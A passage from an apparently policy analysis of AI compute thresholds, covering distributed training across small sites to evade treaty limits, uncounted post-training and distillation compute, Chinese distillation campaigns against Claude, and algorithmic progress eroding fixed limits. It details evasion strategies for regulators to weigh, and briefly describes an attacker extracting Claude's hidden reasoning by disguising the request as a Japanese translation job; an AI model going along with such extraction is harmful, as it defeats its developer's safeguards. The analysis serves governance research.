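Rahman's two-year limit comes from an argument about when long runs stop making sense. If chips, algorithms and budgets are improving quickly, a developer who starts later with better equipment will overtake one who started earlier. The longest worthwhile run is one year divided by the sum of the three growth rates, expressed as natural logarithms. At today's rates it is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow growth to 6 per cent a year for chips, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending:

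1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years

His simulator then estimates the losses from splitting. Merging the copies only occasionally wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the compute, and compression wastes about 1 per cent. The biggest loss comes from averaging copies that have learned different things, which can leave as little as 15 per cent of the compute's value. For the Llama-sized run, only 15 per cent remains after all the losses, which raises the number of sites needed from 95 to 625.

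The cheapest set-ups that the simulator found are:

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute that would produce an equally good model at one well-designed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues' ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (European threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
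| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The result for 10^24 FLOP is the most worrying for Scher and colleagues. H100s run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Two sites using it would break the ban in about 19 months, compared with almost five years for one site using ordinary arithmetic.

At the top of the table, the threat is weaker than the FLOP totals suggest. For a given amount of compute, a model does best with a particular balance between its size and the amount of text it learns from. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer has to train it on far too much text. At 10^26 FLOP, the simulated model gets 51 times the ideal amount for its size, and the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model no better than one well-run site could produce with GPT-4's compute. Rahman points out that developers like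 to overtrain models moderately, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But 51 times is far more than moderate, and the figures do not support his conclusion that split runs could match current frontier models.

He also acknowledges that some of his assumptions favour the developer. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has gathered from the open web. His claim that the set-ups would pass the thresholds by wide margins even in six months can't be true of the cheapest one, whose two sites would reach only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. A developer in a hurry would need more sites, which would make discovery more likely.

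The simulator also extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind its main efficiency estimates. Those experiments used models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, and Rahman applied the estimates to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. The low-compute results are therefore more reliable than the high-compute ones, and he warns that values above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain.

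### What people have actually trained this way

The open record is well short of the simulated runs. The compute figures below, apart from Epoch AI's for INTELLECT-1, use the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

| Model | Parameters | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 sites of 8 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 17 sites at a time, each with at least 8 B200s |
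| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in five data centres |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest finished run split across sites. It scored about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It used half as much compute as Scher and colleagues' limit and about an eightieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Its sites were too large for Rahman's scenario. Each had eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s, so each site would have had to register.

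The other runs show that weaker hardware can take part. *Agora* (2026), the report on Pluralis-8B, describes splitting the model among contributors so that none ever held all of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that single chips in different data centres trained about 65 per cent as fast as chips in one place. The company stopped that run after two days to save money. At that speed, it would have taken almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

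Epoch AI found that the compute in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. On that trend, a run should have exceeded 10^24 FLOP by the summer of 2026, but by December no finished run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have appeared. Epoch AI expects the technology to work at frontier scale but doubts that volunteer projects will gather enough chips to reach it this decade. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much easier to reach than the frontier, since it would take only twice the compute of Covenant-72B.

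### The memory limit and other countermeasures

Scher and colleagues' draft treats chips networked to work together as one cluster, so splitting a run among unregistered sites would already be evasion. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the difficulty is proving it. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

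MIRI has therefore added a memory limit to its proposal, so that a cluster would also have to register if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulations, the developer often chooses 50 older A100 chips, which together are no faster than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Those 50 chips can hold a model of about 240 billion parameters, whereas a site within the new limit can hold about 91 billion.

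MIRI wrote in April that the amendment would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. A month later, Rahman's study kept the fivefold estimate but put the increase in cost at about 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The memory limit does not prevent the cheapest way of exceeding 10^24 FLOP, because both sites in that set-up use 16 H100s and have exactly the permitted amount of memory. MIRI says the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole", but it does so at most for larger runs.

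Rahman also considers restricting internet speeds. Cutting the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but it would also mean restricting everybody's home internet. Monitoring traffic would be nearly useless because most of it is encrypted and a site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American household's upload speed.

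He has more confidence in a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. A split run needs people to install and maintain equipment at hundreds of places, and any of them might report it. He rates the registry and the whistleblower scheme as highly effective against companies, but rates no measure above medium against states. He rates whistleblowing low against states because a foreign reward scheme can't easily reach insiders in a government programme. Location checks also require features that existing chips lack.

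Inspectors might have to visit several sites at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a method in which separate clusters train without waiting for each other and keep going when hardware fails. Rahman infers that closing sites one by one might not stop such a run.

### Whether large secret sites could stay hidden

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that people overstate the problem. They say that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, so a government could watch their chip purchases. They also argue that a divided frontier run would still need either sites too big to hide or conspicuous building work to lay fibre between small ones. The fibre argument has weakened since Covenant-72B was trained over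 ordinary connections, but the argument about purchases still holds because splitting a run increases the number of chips it needs.

Rahman's Llama-sized run takes 31,250 A100s, together about as fast as 9,900 H100s. A single site of about 1,500 H100s could do the same work in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to detect, so a government that could hide one medium-sized site would have little reason to run 625 small ones. Splitting makes sense only if regulators can find almost every cluster above 16 chips. Regulators that capable would probably also know where most chips were, and a developer would struggle to collect tens of thousands of them in secret.

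This reasoning is less reassuring about low limits, which take few chips to break. Ansari considers the strongest sceptical argument to be that regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Two sites with 32 H100s between them are already hard to find, and a registry would have to be almost complete for so few chips to be missing from it.

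Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because the sites exchange updates less often. The startup Prime Intellect has used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a reasoning model called INTELLECT-2. A single site of 16 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' post-training limit in six months without splitting the run.

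## How much capability comes from compute outside the count

A developer doesn't need hundreds of secret sites if it can get the same capability from compute that the rule leaves out. In a 2025 essay with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI made three objections to the usual practice of adding pretraining and post-training compute together. An operation in one stage can add far more capability than one in another. Developers also spend compute on methods that belong to neither stage. Finally, tools and extra compute at the time of use make a model more capable after training. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so the total was still a reasonable guide to capability.

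### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program or another model can check. The developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, then repeats the cycle thousands of times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, scored 10 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. This training took one-fifth as much compute as pretraining.

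OpenAI's o1 probably needed even less. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o and spent less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute on the reasoning training. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. But o1 also works longer on each answer than GPT-4o does, so training does not explain the whole gain.

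European and Californian law both count reinforcement learning compute, but they give every operation the same weight. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 1.6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold of 10^25. If each reinforcement learning operation counted five times, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25. Nobody knows the right weight, and Epoch AI points out that the capability gained from reinforcement learning may depend on how strong the pretrained model and the grader are.

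Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote, against four to five times a year for pretraining. At that rate, a stage that starts at a tenth of pretraining would catch up within about half a year, and then could grow only as fast as the developer's whole budget. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. If he is right, further gains will take enough compute to show up in a FLOP count. The count is least likely to detect gains that take little compute, such as R1-Zero's.

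A limit on pretraining loss would not register any of these gains, and the clearest evidence comes from Kaplan. 机器之心 reproduces the figures in which he compares each model's loss with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
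| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within one company. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, more than three times the gap between Anthropic's best public model and its unreleased November model. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

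Outsiders can't check the scores. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, the AECI uses item response theory, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The figures also don't separate what o1 and o3 gained in training from what they gain by thinking longer. Still, the public index changed at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

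A loss limit would also give developers a reason to move work between stages. Kaplan warned, according to 机器之心, that laboratories could include ordinary next-word prediction in the reinforcement learning stage. A developer could stop pretraining at the permitted loss, record the score, and then continue much the same training but call it reinforcement learning. A FLOP total that covers both stages would still count this work. To detect it with a loss limit, an evaluator would have to measure the model's loss again during post-training.

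### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

In pretraining, a model learns from the one word that comes next in a text. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to all the possible next words. After "I really like", the text might continue with "chocolate", while the teacher also rates "cake" and "dogs" as likely, so the student learns more from each sentence. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute. Meta used distillation for its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models, with a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

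Three amounts of compute contribute to a student model: the compute used to train it, to train its teacher, and to generate the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI finds that policies typically count only the first. The European Commission exempts the teacher's training compute, whereas Casper and colleagues would count it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model in this way can cut training compute by up to about ten times. Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators adjust for the saving, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might count as 2 × 10^25.

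A strong model can also write training text. Generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, an unusually large share. European law counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. Synthetic data is getting harder to define. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter text or add reasoning steps to mathematics problems, and current rules don't clearly cover either use.

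Reward models grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and their quality helps determine what the model learns. To build one, a lab may generate millions of answers to train it on. Researchers at OpenAI partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI gives no figure for the compute used to build reward models, and the Commission leaves their training out of its count.

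### Reusing or enlarging an existing model

A developer can also continue training an old model instead of starting a stronger one from scratch. The Commission adds up the compute from a single developer's training stages, but it leaves independent companies the one-third allowance. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold of 15 per cent for counting fine-tuning under American rules. They chose it because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2 per cent once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute.

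R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 20 per cent, between the two limits. An independent company that did the same to another developer's model would stay within the European allowance, even with a gain like the rise from 10 to 71 per cent in the mathematics competition. That gain suggests that the 2 per cent figure, which comes from older kinds of fine-tuning, is too low for reasoning training.

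Model expansion means adding layers or width to a trained model and then continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it saves 20 to 76 per cent of training compute. A model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could then take between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, so the larger savings would bring it below the European threshold. They propose that regulators add the saving back. A regulator would have to multiply the reported total by about four to cancel a saving of 76 per cent, but by only 1.25 to cancel a saving of 20 per cent. The regulator would therefore need to know how the developer expanded the model as well as how much compute the training used.

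### Extra computing at the time of use

A developer can also train a model with less compute and have it use more on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model can usually match one trained with about 100 times more compute if it uses 100 to 1,000 times more than the efficient amount on each answer. In mathematics and coding, it can match one trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute, but only if it uses 100,000 to a million times more on each answer. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks.

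The exchange works only within limits, and it makes each answer expensive. The expense would deter a company serving millions of customers, but it would matter less to one trying to solve a few hard problems in AI research, which is the use that most worries supporters of a halt.

Tools have a similar effect and use little compute. Claude Code gives Anthropic's models access to external tools and databases, which makes them much better at programming. OpenAI's o3 also does considerably better with tools than without them, though its training compute is the same.

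Training compute totals don't include any of this. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to consider the compute used to run a model when they calculate thresholds, but a developer can't know before release how much compute its customers will use. A capability test can measure the effect if testers use the same tools and as much compute as a determined user would. Dean and Larsen's audit would also cover a company's internal use of models for capabilities research.

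### One project, several totals

The ratios from R1-Zero and phi-4 make it possible to add up a whole project. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and uses as its teacher the model from the 90-day run on 10,000 chips. The teacher writes private synthetic data for the student. No published ratio exists for reward models, so the table assumes a tenth of pretraining:

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
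|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, one-fifth of pretraining | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data, one-quarter of pretraining | 2 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Reward models, one-tenth of pretraining | 8 × 10^23 | 1.24 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

Counting only pretraining and post-training gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The Commission's rule also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which raises the total to 1.16 × 10^25, above the threshold. Publishing the synthetic data first could bring the total back to 9.6 × 10^24, and even without that, the excess could go unnoticed within the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error. Casper and colleagues would count everything in the table, which would bring the total to more than four times the threshold.

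The real total would be higher still, because a project also includes experiments and versions that the developer discards. The Frontier Model Forum would leave discarded versions and repeated computation out of the count. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

The teacher in this example is above the European threshold, so its developer already has duties for it. The teacher would be a bigger problem in a halt, because a model trained before the agreement took effect would be lawful, and Scher and colleagues' plan would let people go on using it. A developer could then distil from it with a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

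### The campaigns to distil American models

The teacher may also belong to a competitor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, and DeepSeek on reasoning.

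By September, Anthropic had observed many more exchanges, nearly 200 million in five campaigns, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. It attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba.

Many of the campaigns tried to extract Claude's chain of thought, because a smaller model can learn to reason by imitating it. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. One attacker got around this by disguising the request as a translation job and asking for the model's "working memory" in Japanese.

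In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that DeepSeek had used distillation in training R1 and V3.

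How much the Chinese models owe to distillation is disputed. The agencies call it the core of the firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures, which cover campaigns by seven laboratories, do not measure how widespread distillation is across China's AI industry. A count of exchanges measures how much text left Claude, but not how much of it a developer trained on or how much the model improved. The boundary of acceptable practice is also unclear. Anthropic and the agencies both accept distillation as a legitimate technique, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

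A rough calculation shows why a FLOP count would barely register such a campaign. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, or about 1.5 × 10^11 in all. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on them once would take:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 1.5 per cent of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP needed to pretrain a model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens. If the exchanges were long agent sessions of 10,000 tokens each, the share would be 15 per cent. Either way, there would be too little text to replace pretraining, but it would serve as post-training material, which fits the abilities the campaigns targeted.

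### Why distillation is hard to attribute

The student's developer can report its own compute accurately and still give a misleading picture, because another company paid for the teacher's training. The developer usually can't report the teacher's total, since companies rarely publish these figures. Most observers overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models until McCandlish corrected them in December.

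Casper and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty. Their rules cover services that a developer buys, and they would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute when the developer can't know how much compute a closed model used to answer its queries. That estimate would include the compute used to produce the answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the model.

A regulator would also have to find out who asked the questions. NSA, CISA and FBI describe firms that spread their requests over several providers and used resellers that automatically disguise the customer's details. The firms also kept costs low by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, so a spending threshold would not help much. Even after tracing the accounts, a regulator would need the student model's training data to prove that the model was trained on the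 answers.

If the teacher's full compute counted towards every student, modest models that 20 small companies each distilled from the same 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP teacher would all exceed the European threshold, whatever they could do. Much public text now comes from AI models, so a strict rule could also apply to almost any developer that trains on web pages.

### Proposed remedies

Counting upstream compute works best when one company trains both teacher and student. An auditor with access to the company's logs could find the teacher, the synthetic data and the reward models, and Dean and Larsen's scheme would class producing them all as capabilities work. When someone else owns the teacher, a regulator could use Pistillo and Villalobos's multiplier of up to ten without knowing the teacher's total compute, but would still have to prove that distillation took place.

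A separate limit on post-training compute would apply no matter who trained the teacher. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, whose post-training used roughly eight times that much, about a fifth of its total compute. Training the 500-billion-parameter student on the 151 million exchanges would take four or five times the limit, but a 100-billion-parameter student would need only about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the limit.

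Such a limit would also give developers a reason to relabel work in the opposite direction from the one Kaplan fears. A developer could mix a teacher model's answers into its pretraining text and present the whole run as pretraining. Phi-4 shows that pretraining can use a large share of synthetic data. An inspector would have to examine the dataset to detect this, since the operations look the same in both stages.

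Companies could also restrict access to their strongest models. Anthropic already bars customers in some regions and hides most of its models' reasoning, but the campaigns got around both measures, partly through a grey market of proxies that the agencies call "transfer stations". A model used only internally is safer from distillation by customers, though not from theft. Restricting access also doesn't stop a company from distilling its own models.

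Distillation also conflicts with the plans for pacing. Dean and Larsen's cap would shift much of a company's compute to serving customers, which would give distillers far more answers to collect. A halt at the frontier would give developers behind the frontier time to catch up, unless the leading companies kept their best models from the public or became much better at detecting distillation.

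## How fast better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

Even if a regulator counted every operation in a project, including the teacher model's, a fixed limit would still weaken, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Better model designs, training settings and training text all raise this algorithmic efficiency. This makes a conditional halt harder to design, because a developer can improve its methods without cheating and still train a model that stays under the limit but has abilities the regulator meant to rule out.

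### Estimates of the yearly fall

Researchers most often say that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which put the halving time at about eight months. Epoch AI tried dozens of statistical models and got a wide range of rates. The paper covered only pretraining, so its estimate leaves out the gains developers have since made through reinforcement learning.

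Most later estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price customers pay for a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for about threefold a year, using only open models to control for competition and adjusting for falling hardware prices. That figure describes the cost of running models, so it supports the training estimate only indirectly. The same is true of the finding in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

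MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives by far the highest estimate, a 60-fold fall each year in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, or a halving every two months. For each level of a capability index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the resulting rates, with weights the author chose by judgement. In the forum discussion, the author defended the result against outliers by pointing to three levels without them, where the fall was still 16- to 26-fold.

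The method measures how quickly models trained with little compute catch up with abilities that earlier models have shown. Some of those models may have been distilled from a stronger one, and their FLOP totals would leave out the compute used to train it. A rate of 60 is therefore weak evidence of how fast a developer could pass the frontier with little compute. It is more relevant to a halt meant to keep existing abilities from spreading.

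The usual figure may also be too high for a world with a fixed limit. Earlier work credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, about 2.5-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations one at a time from small training runs and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations from the wider literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. Their explanation is that some methods improve efficiency only in large runs. By extrapolation, they attribute most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two such changes: the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of text.

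Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from developers using more compute every year. If so, a fixed limit on compute would also slow gains in efficiency, and a lower limit would slow them more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress directly at small scale. They combined the publicly known training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better text improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han scored the models on fairly easy benchmarks, which added noise, and had no access to the unpublished methods of the leading companies.

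### What a limit of 10^25 FLOP allows after two years

If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a limit L allows after t years what once took L × r^t. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a threefold fall:

10^25 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate chosen makes a great difference:

| Yearly fall in compute | What the limit allows after one year | After two years | Time until it allows what once took 10^26 FLOP |
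|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 7 months |

The trend in the last row cannot continue for long, because it soon passes every model that developers have trained and leaves none to catch up with. Even the middle rows are a problem for a regulator who hopes to set a limit and leave it unchanged.

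Better algorithms also make training sites easier to hide, because a run needs fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, an equally capable one would take about 1,000 two years later. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites to become hard to detect. The price of computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the cost of the run would fall almost fourfold a year.

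### Which Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP

McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each, which showed how far efficiency had already advanced at one company. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company later clarified that the figure includes post-training, so moving work out of pretraining can't explain it.

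Anthropic did not say which models it meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public clues, replied to the post that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, fell below the line. His reading fits an earlier guess by Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. Greenblatt inferred that from Anthropic's total compute supply, and the disclosure neither confirms nor refutes it.

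Nesov estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but he now thinks it used about half as many chips as he had assumed. Such estimates are difficult partly because outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations. A chip performs more 8-bit than 16-bit operations in the same time, so a limit in FLOP is ambiguous unless the counting rule specifies the format.

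People who favour compute limits disagree about how seriously better algorithms undermine those limits. One commenter, backslashN, worries about a proposal called Plan A, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that regulators monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes less compute than the plan's designers thought, dangerous training could soon be possible on unmonitored clusters. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A assumes.

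Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods available since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. On those guesses, large clusters still matter. But a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which would have stopped the original Fable 5.0, would just about allow an equally capable model within the year.

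### The quarrel over a 10^25 line in federal law

Anthropic wrote a draft federal bill that uses the 10^25 FLOP threshold the company has been asking for. After the draft leaked in October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he said that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

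McCandlish's figures, published days later, undercut the factor of 100. Most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed line, and some may have been below it. A line at 10^26 would miss models that advanced the frontier. Sacks's "eventually" is better supported, because Kumar and Manning forecast more than 150 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. A revenue test like California's would exempt most of the startups he has in mind and still cover Anthropic.

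Nor would a lower line last. At a threefold yearly fall, the gain from lowering it tenfold is gone after 25 months.

The draft's threshold would decide which models the law covers, and would not stop training. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as writing that the company was still working out whether its ideas on pacing could become legislation. Safety advocates attacked the draft from the opposite side to Sacks, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

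### Lowering the limit, or tying it to capability

The simplest remedy is to lower the limit on a schedule. A regulator who expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year would divide the limit by three every year, taking 10^25 FLOP down to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. But the regulator has to guess the rate. If the compute needed actually fell sixfold each year, the most capable lawful model would still improve each year as though its developer had twice the compute. If it fell only twofold, the limit would in effect tighten by a third each year and forbid models the regulator had earlier considered safe.

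A falling limit also requires closer surveillance. Barnett points out that dangerous models would eventually be trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, so the size at which clusters must register has to fall too. Scher and colleagues start this registration threshold at 16 H100s. Divided by three each year, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

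A regulator could choose a reference model and regularly reset the limit to just below the least compute with which anybody had matched it, instead of guessing where the limit should be. That requires a capability score that works across years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to provide one by putting results on a common scale, and estimates how much capability improved at a fixed compute budget. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. A regulator who relied on the median could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

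Indexing also depends on honest compute figures, which companies seldom publish. And it lags, because someone has to train the efficient model before the regulator can learn that it is possible. If the lag is six months and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the limit would be too loose by a factor of 1.7. At MIRI's 60-fold rate, the factor would be almost eight.

### Restricting the research itself

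Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because a government can lower a limit but can't withdraw a method that researchers already know. Ideally, the restrictions would cover only research that raises general capabilities.

Inspectors could enforce limits on algorithm research by keeping track of the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be less effective if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. It would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, since there would be fewer people to interview and the work would go on wherever a model was running.

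If better text has improved efficiency more than better recipes have, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a ban on new model designs would not affect the larger source of improvement. Collecting and filtering text is ordinary work at any company that trains a model, so it would be hard to forbid in general. Restrictions would also hurt the public, because the methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train overlap with those that make useful ones cheaper to run.

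Larsen and colleagues would still restrict research on pretraining algorithms, mainly to reduce the overhang.

### What builds up under each kind of limit

The overhang takes a different form under each plan for slowing AI down:

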